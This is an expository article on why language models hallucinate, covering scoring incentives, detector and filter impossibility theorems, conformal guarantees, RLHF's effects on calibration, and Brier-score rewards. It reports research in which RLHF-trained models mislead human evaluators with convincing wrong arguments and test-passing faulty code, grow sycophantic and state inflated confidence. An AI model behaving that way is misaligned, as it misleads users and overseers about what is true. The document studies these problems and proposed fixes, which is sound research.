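Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are usually scored discourages this. Suppose a model's best answer has a chance *c* of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, answering earns *c* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Since *c* can't be negative, guessing never lowers the average score. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, random guesses would earn about 2.7 points on average, while abstaining would earn none.

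Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed in the preprint graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but "I don't know" may score lower on its rubric than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Web search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

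The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold *t*, and take away t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. The average gain from answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t shows that this is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2. (The preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, and the journal version corrects it.) The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to t = 0.5, where the penalty is one point. Terven and colleagues used the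 same rule at t = 0.85, with all the points scaled down.

Exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. A single model could then score best under every penalty, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a bold model will score best under some penalties and a cautious one under others.

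They tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models from the second half of 2025. Each model answered alone, and then with a consistency check in which it compared two of its own answers and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated: alone → with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1: alone → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
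| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check cut errors for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the check improved every score. Kalai and colleagues also report small gains when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but in that case they replaced the check with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers.

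At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The derivation assumes that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right, and these models evidently overestimated theirs. Stating a threshold of 75% helps little if a model can't distinguish an answer that is 75% likely to be right from one that is 50% likely.

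The trial also changed only prompts and scoring. It supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't show that adopting the new scoring would lead developers to build models that hallucinate less in ordinary conversations, where users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of wrong answers suggests that developers can reduce errors without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

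### What a detector can learn from examples

If the model keeps guessing, a hallucination detector could still catch its errors, but the detector has to learn what is true. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied whether it can do so from true examples alone in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

In this setup, each possible world is the set of all statements that would be true in it. The detector has a list of these worlds, without the actual one marked. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement is true in any given world on the list, and whether the language model can produce it. After each example, it must judge whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its judgment is always right.

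Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can do this only if it could also work out which world is the actual one, a classic problem in learning theory that has no solution for most collections of worlds. In a simple example, all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit are. The model can produce every statement. After a detector has seen true statements up to number 1,000, it can't tell whether the limit is 1,000, in which case the model hallucinates, or there is no limit, in which case it doesn't. Seeing true statements up to 2,000, or any later number, leaves the same uncertainty.

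Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one whole number, and describe detection there as impossible. This appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown will eventually equal that whole number, and the detector can then test the model's output against it. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.

Giving the detector false statements labelled as false removes the obstacle, because it then only has to check whether the model can produce any of them. Every false statement eventually appears among the labelled examples, so the detector will catch any model that produces one. This works for every countable collection of worlds, meaning one whose worlds we can number first, second, third and so on.

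Neither half of the result applies directly to a product. The case where detection is possible requires every statement to be labeled eventually, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a reliable detector would need. Their detector also judges the model's whole output at once. Almost any real chatbot produces some falsehoods, so the detector would correctly report that it hallucinates, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular date. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier question, whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen level.

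They also take the theorem as support for RLHF, since human feedback supplies negative examples. This argument is only partly convincing, because the theorem requires statements labelled true or false, while RLHF collects preferences. A judge can prefer the better-sounding of two false answers without labelling either one false.

### When an exact filter exists

Some filters would fail even with unlimited examples, because no algorithm can make the decision they need. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November preprint by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), defines a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper assumes that the language model can produce any finite string of text. An exact guard then exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is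 decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a given text belongs to it.

An algorithm that decides whether a text is forbidden can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build such an algorithm. Given a text, the algorithm searches through all prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that makes the model produce that text. The search always succeeds because the model can produce any text. The guard's verdict on the result then determines whether the text is forbidden.

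If the set is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. Adding a list of corrections to a guard with only finitely many mistakes would make it exact, which the theorem rules out. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Falsehood can be undecidable in this sense. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no algorithm can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so no guard can block all the false ones and pass all the true ones. But an algorithm can decide whether a text contains certain banned phrases, or whether a sentence of arithmetic that uses only addition is true.

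Most confident errors in ordinary use are nothing like Gödel's sentences. A filter with a complete and correct register of births could check birthdays exactly, so the obstacle is missing information. Kalai and Vempala similarly argue that there is no clear statistical reason why a model must misstate a document it summarizes or translates, because a checker that can spot such mistakes can remove them.

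Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has limits. Real systems limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact guard always exists in principle, if only as an enormous table. No general method can construct these tables for an undecidable policy, and the theorem doesn't show what resources any particular guard would need.

A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can also enforce a ban on listed actions without mistakes. It can't do the same for false sentences that the program delivers to a reader, unless the falsehoods in question are decidable. Amer and colleagues conclude that people who write a rule that depends on meaning should state what error rate they tolerate and under what conditions of use.

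*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and co-authors, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are serious computational barriers to filtering both prompts and answers for harmful content. An exact filter might therefore exist but be too slow to use. The paper also argues that judgment can't be left to a filter outside the model. The result concerns harmful content and doesn't establish how many ordinary factual errors a filter fast enough to use would miss.

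### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The most direct reply to impossibility results of this kind is that they don't account for how often the errors occur. An earlier argument from computability theory holds that any language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but proves that the probability of meeting such an input can be made negligible, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm.

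Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for guards. However people use a model, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of its output. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else lets no forbidden text through and wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of output. It still makes infinitely many mistakes, but nearly all of them are on texts that hardly ever occur.

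Both replies show only that a good model or guard exists. According to the 2025 paper, its conclusion holds whether or not anyone could realistically assemble the necessary data, and making the guard would require someone to classify every text in its finite set. The replies do show that a model with infinitely many possible errors need not make errors frequently. They don't conflict with the singleton bound, which applies to a calibrated model trained on a limited amount of data.

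### Guarantees from a calibration sample

Developers can already use conformal methods to guarantee a limit on how often a filter will fail on new answers. These methods set the filter's cut-off using a sample of answers that someone has already checked. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes the version that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced for language models in 2024, which splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes the doubtful ones.

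*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes how to set the cut-off using the false claims in the sample, meaning those that the reference answer doesn't support. For each checked answer, the developer records the highest score that any false claim received. If there are 99 checked answers and the developer will accept a 10% failure rate, the developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.82, the filter keeps only claims that score above 0.82. There is then at least a 90% probability that a reference answer would support every claim left in a new answer.

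If the new answer comes from the same pool as the 99 old ones, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is a 90% chance that it falls within the first 90, in which case the filter deletes that claim and every other false claim in the answer.

All 100 places are equally likely if the new question and the checked ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, as with cards in a shuffled deck. A developer who sets the cut-off on trivia and then applies it to medical questions loses the guarantee. The same can happen if users' questions change over time or the developer updates the model. The method also depends on people or reliable records to label the claims in the sample, much as Karbasi and colleagues' detector depends on labelled errors.

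Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If nine-tenths of the questions are easy and the filter succeeds on 95% of them, it can succeed on just 45% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this weakness and cites work by Cherian and co-authors that extends the guarantee to separate groups of prompts.

Filters meet this guarantee by deleting content. Even a filter with a poor score can meet it by deleting nearly everything, including true claims, because an empty answer contains no false ones. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies a related method to models that describe images, defines the risk as zero when no claim remains. It also gives a different guarantee, that the average share of false claims among those kept stays below a chosen level, so an individual answer may still contain some. The amount of useful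 text that remains depends mainly on how well the score separates true claims from false ones, which the conformal procedure doesn't improve.

Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) discusses a version that keeps the chain of reasoning intact, but this version requires information about which claims depend on which, and that may not be available. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole answers that score well instead of removing claims afterwards. It reports that this produces more useful answers than the ordinary filter at the desired level of factuality, especially where claims depend on one another.

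Another kind of guarantee applies to a set of answers. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a method that aims to return a set containing at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. That may suit a user who can check several candidates. But if a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, the set would need 329 of the 365 dates to have a 90% chance of including the right one.

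### Limiting false alarms

In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) bound a different mistake, the false alarm, in which a detector flags a question that the model answers correctly. They combine several existing scores, most of which measure how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

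For each score, the method compares the new question with a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. If 19 of 999 such questions score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (1 + 19) ÷ (1 + 999) = 0.02, so a score this high is unusual for a correctly answered question. Using several scores makes it more likely that one will look unusual by chance, so the method requires stronger evidence. For four scores and a false-alarm limit of 10%, it flags the question if the lowest p-value is at most about 0.012, the two lowest are both at most 0.024, the three lowest are all at most 0.036, or all four are at most 0.048. A small safety margin lowers these limits slightly. Two p-values of 0.02 would be enough to flag the question, but a single one would not.

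This guarantee also requires the new questions to resemble the calibration set, and it depends on how Li and colleagues define a correct answer. In their experiments, a question counted as answered correctly if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough wording with the reference answer. Similar wording is only a rough measure of truth, since "3 July 1975" and "3 June 1975" are different dates with nearly the same text.

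The bound doesn't cover missed errors. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a 10% bound means the detector should flag at most about 80 of those. It could catch all 200 wrong answers or none of them, and a detector that never flagged anything would also meet the bound.

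## Training experiments: what preference training does to confidence

How well a filter based on a model's own confidence works depends on how training has changed that confidence. Kalai and colleagues' proof explains why a base model tends to be calibrated, but few people use base models. The models behind chatbots also go through instruction tuning and usually RLHF, which optimise for something other than predicting text. Several groups have compared models before and after these steps, and their results partly conflict.

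### How RLHF turns choices into rewards

The reward model in RLHF learns from raters' choices between two answers, A and B. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual design, a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, instead of predicting words. The rewards of two answers predict which one a rater will pick:

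P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability. The predicted probability that A is preferred is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A is ahead by one point, and 95% if A is ahead by three. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would change nothing. Training minimizes the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). For a single pair, this is 0.31 if the chosen answer is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind.

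The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise the average of

r − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability)

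where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely costs 0.23 points. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model.

The model that best balances reward and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r ÷ β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This can spoil calibration even if the reward model ranks answers well. Suppose a base model gives one date a probability of 60% and another 40%, and on such questions the more likely date is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores the more likely date one point higher, and β is 0.5. The weights become 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and 0.4, so the trained model gives the more likely date a probability of 4.43 ÷ 4.83, or 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

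The ranking stays the same in this example. A date that started at 90% ends at 98.5%, still above the one that ended at 92%. A filter could in principle separate the two, but only with a cut-off in the narrow band between 92% and 98.5%.

### Where truth can drop out

The formula includes raters' choices but has no term for truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how highly the reward model scores it. RLHF raises the reward-model score, which stands in for the person's approval. The paper cites earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering.

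Raters who can't check a birthday might prefer "He was born on 3 July" to "I think it was 3 July, but I'm not sure" 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the unhedged version one point higher, since σ(1) is 0.73. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.5, a model that started out using both versions equally often would end up using the unhedged one 88% of the time, even if the date were always false.

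### Token probabilities before and after

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early comparison of a large commercial model before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the now common view that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

The damage varies a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right 55% of the time. This comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF because it is between two different models, not one model before and after RLHF.

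Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF separately. They measured the token probabilities of LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta, on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, completing names in Wikipedia passages, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Instruction tuning generally raised the calibration error, which kept growing with further passes over the training data. Adding RLHF did not raise the error significantly further, even after three passes.

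Zhu and colleagues compared two sets of instruction data, matched in size, and found that Alpaca harmed calibration more than a set of conversations written by volunteers. Alpaca consists of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. They suspect that its examples are too alike, and an analysis of the responses did show less variety. On the exam questions, the model trained on the volunteers' conversations was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, and only later became worse.

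Their RLHF run was mild. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small number of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had prevented most of the damage. The reward model also learned from answers ranked by GPT-4, so the run didn't test the effect of human raters' preference for confident answers.

Newer open models are still overconfident after post-training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors on multiple-choice questions of 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 16.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.8% for Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the three models. On MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, the base Qwen model's confidence varied widely, while the post-trained version's confidence clustered near 100%.

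Luo and colleagues also compared the layers of Llama-3.1-8B with and without post-training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can translate the state of each layer into probabilities for the answer options. On questions where both versions chose the same option, the layers differed very little, but the post-trained version's final confidence was inflated. On questions where they chose different options, the two versions stayed close through the early layers and then split sharply at a layer in the middle. Overconfidence can therefore arise in at least two ways, because post-training can inflate the confidence that results from much the same computation or change the computation itself.

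Both respond to a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number before turning them into probabilities. If two options have raw scores of 4 and 0, the model is 98% confident in the first, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88%. Luo and colleagues chose the divisor without an answer key, using the base model as a reference, and cut the three errors to 2.9%, 2.4% and 5.2%. But the correction never changes which answer the model chooses. The ranking of answers by confidence across questions also stays the same with two options, and can change only somewhat with four. A filter would therefore get more accurate percentages, but would separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better, if at all.

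Some commercial models give a filter even less information. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a raw probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Each model's answers at 1.0 are tied, so no cut-off can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The ties may not all come from post-training, and there are no base versions of these models to check against.

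### Reward models favour high stated confidence

The evidence against RLHF is more direct for the confidence a model states, which users see, than for its token probabilities. Leng and colleagues asked four openly available models to answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Two of the models had been through preference training, one with PPO and one with DPO, and the other two were the same models just before that training. The earlier versions used a fairly broad range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

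To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public set that marks one answer in each pair as better, and attached random confidence ratings. When they gave a reward model the same answer twice, once with a rating from 7 to 10 and once with a rating from 0 to 3, it consistently scored the confident copy higher, for worse and better answers alike. When they attached the high rating to the worse answer and the low rating to the better one, the reward model picked the worse answer much more often than it had without ratings.

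This is good evidence of a bias, because the two copies differed only in the number. It also fits how developers collect preferences. Ordinary training pairs rarely contain confidence ratings, so a reward model has little chance to learn that an 8 on a wrong answer is worse than a 2. But the test put a bare number at the end of an answer, so it is weaker evidence about words such as "certainly".

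The effect on calibration is less clear than the bias. Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO worsens calibration, and when Mistral-7B answered without reasoning first, its calibration error rose on five of six test sets, by less than two percentage points each time. Under the same conditions, Llama3-8B's calibration error fell on four of the six, including CommonsenseQA, where it went from 0.208 to 0.173.

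Higher accuracy probably explains this fall in calibration error. PPO raised the Llama model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, so its confidence rose slightly, from 92.6% to 93.7%. A developer who tracked only the calibration error would see an improvement and miss this rise in confidence.

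In the same results, the Llama model's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 across the six test sets, before and after PPO. Its stated confidence already separated right answers from wrong ones poorly before preference training, so the training had little room to make it worse.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different stages of training. Luo and colleagues compare a base model with a finished one, so their result includes the effect of instruction tuning. Zhu and colleagues start their RLHF run from a model that instruction tuning has already made worse. Post-training as a whole can therefore damage calibration even if RLHF added little further damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

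The results also depend on how confidence is measured. Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities, whereas Leng and colleagues used stated ratings, and the two can differ. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the conversation format separately affects confidence, citing a 2026 experiment in which instruction-tuned models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

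Differences in data and training strength could explain the rest. Uniform instruction data did more harm than varied data, LoRA did less harm than full training, and a weak drift penalty allows bigger changes than a strong one. For models that handle images as well as text, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning. Nobody yet knows how much of this applies to the largest current models, because their developers don't publish calibration figures and outsiders can't test the intermediate versions.

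### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In another task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers).

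For the story questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests. Approval rose in all three cases, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed.

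The more informative figure is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted on tasks the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

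Evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests. But the models' outputs had changed. Before RLHF, a model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B, or invent evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, but looked better to the evaluator.

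Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was normal RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report from the published code that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, they had no basis for rewarding the right choice. The model in training did receive the story, but it was cut from an average of roughly 5,000 tokens to about 480. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the rerun, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

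They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before it answered. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but went back to using missing and shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, and the change of model or the added reasoning explains some of the rest.

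The first author of the original study told the critics that human judges in earlier work hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. They also found that the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

The criticism is strong, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. Nobody knows whether evaluators would have accepted more of the wrong answers that remained at 72% accuracy. The original experiment is best read as showing what happens when neither the reward nor the model has access to the facts. These conditions also occur in ordinary preference training, for example when a rater compares two birthdays without looking either up. The increases of 18 to 24 points can't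 be used as an estimate for a commercial model.

### Agreeing with the user

A rater with a mistaken belief may also prefer the answer that shares it. Models trained on such choices can become sycophantic, meaning they agree with the user instead of giving the correct answer. If the agreeing answer wins 65% of such comparisons, the reward model learns to score it about 0.6 points higher, just as it would if the answer had won on merit. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing work by Sharma and co-authors, say that RLHF can increase sycophancy and that models then adjust their confidence to the user's beliefs.

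This kind of error is hard to catch with the tests described so far. Benchmark questions are neutral, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still give in to a user who mistakenly writes "It was 3 July, wasn't it?" A confidence cut-off set on neutral questions could also fail when the user's view supports the wrong answer.

The strength of the effect probably depends on who gives the feedback. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators, who judge answers to other people's requests, from users, who rate the answers they get themselves. They accept that optimising for users' ratings has already led to misleading behaviour in real products, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 is a well-known case of sycophancy. They are less convinced that ordinary RLHF with annotators produces much misleading behaviour. Wen and colleagues point out, as a limit of the earlier evidence,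 that Sharma and co-authors explicitly told a model to deceive when testing whether it could mislead people.

### Changing what the reward measures

If the reward causes the problem, developers can change the reward. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing so without any answer key. In one, they trained the reward model further on copies of answers with high and low ratings, so that it learned to favour high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. In the other, they left the reward model alone, removed the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) before scoring, and then adjusted the score r:

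adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (s − 0.5)

If the average score is zero, an answer that scores 1 gets an adjusted score of 1.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 when it states 10%. An answer that scores −1 gets −1.8 at 90% and −0.2 at 10%. High confidence now raises the adjusted score only for answers that originally score above average.

For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, this adjustment cut the calibration error from 0.173 with plain PPO to 0.046, with slightly higher accuracy. AUROC only rose from 0.582 to 0.584, so the confidence percentages became much more accurate on average but were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the reward model scores a false answer above average, the adjustment also encourages the model to be confident in that answer.

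Developers can remove this weakness by checking the claims in both answers against a reliable record and marking the more accurate answer as better, instead of asking which one a rater likes. The formula for the reward model stays the same. Wen and colleagues tested a similar method as a control, rewarding actual correctness instead of apparent correctness. Their models were right more often, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues is consistent with this, since accuracy rose sharply once the reward model was given the story.

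Preferences based on facts take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to check the claims. They also don't by themselves teach a model to express doubt. If two answers give the same correct date, one flatly and one with a hedge, both pass a fact check, and the rater may again choose between them by taste.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Damani and colleagues put confidence itself into the reward. Their model gives an answer and states a probability q that the answer is right. It earns

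reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used for weather forecasts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook that presents the method, works out the two best cases: a right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

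Suppose an answer really has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different q. The squared difference is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Subtracting the penalty from the expected value of c, which is p, gives the expected reward:

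p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model gets an average reward of 0.49 for stating 70% confidence and 0.40 for stating 100%. When the stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p². This grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn of this risk in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. The correctness term prevents it, because a deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and any honest attempt earns p².

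Some other proper scoring rules would fail here. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty. If a model has a 50% chance of being correct and states 50% confidence, its penalty is ln 2, or 0.69, while the correctness term adds only 0.5 on average. Its average reward would be −0.19, so it would do better to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which scores 0.

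Ordinary training on right-or-wrong answers gives a model no reason to state a confidence q below 100%, since q has no effect on the reward. The t/(1 − t) penalty gives it a reason to abstain, but only when its confidence is below the threshold t that the developer chose. The Brier reward trains the model to state its confidence as a number, and each user can decide later how high that number must be to accept an answer.

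### Measured gains and their limits

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. In the table, "right-or-wrong reward" is the ordinary method. The two rows below it use the same trained model but take the confidence from somewhere else.

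| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
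| Brier reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model whose stated confidence is always 100% has an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error equal to its error rate, and the measured values match this almost exactly (1 − 0.63 = 0.37, and 1 − 0.539 = 0.46). On HotpotQA, the calibration error still fell below the base model's because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error went up.

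The Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. It also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so unlike the adjustment that Leng and colleagues tried, it made confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. But the ordinary model's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions, so the model already had this information and ordinary training had kept it out of its stated confidence. Outside HotpotQA, the Brier-trained model had an AUROC of 0.68, higher than any of the alternatives.

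An AUROC just under 0.7 is still low for a filter, since the filter that Yona and colleagues simulated at a similar AUROC lost about half of the correct answers.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not from extra reasoning. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model reached 0.09 without that analysis.

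Outside the training domain, a calibration error of 0.21 means that confidence and accuracy still differ by 21 percentage points on average. The Brier-trained model also gave inconsistent probabilities on unfamiliar sets. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the stated probabilities often added up to more than 100%.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first showed one version of the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. That version had the lowest calibration error on both mathematics (0.08) and other subjects (0.18), but its accuracy on the other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version that was not shown the examples.

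These results come from one small model and from questions whose short answers a program can check. Preference training mostly covers requests without such answers, like advice or summaries, where nobody can mark the whole text as correct (c = 1) or incorrect (c = 0). To use the Brier reward there, a developer would have to split the text into claims and have each one checked, or let another model decide what is true.

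## Critique experiments: written principles, self-correction and second models

When no program can check whether an answer is correct, a developer can have a model critique it, either the model that wrote the answer or a different one. This costs far less than paying people to check every claim, but it reduces false answers only if the critic flags errors and leaves correct statements alone.

### How Constitutional AI works

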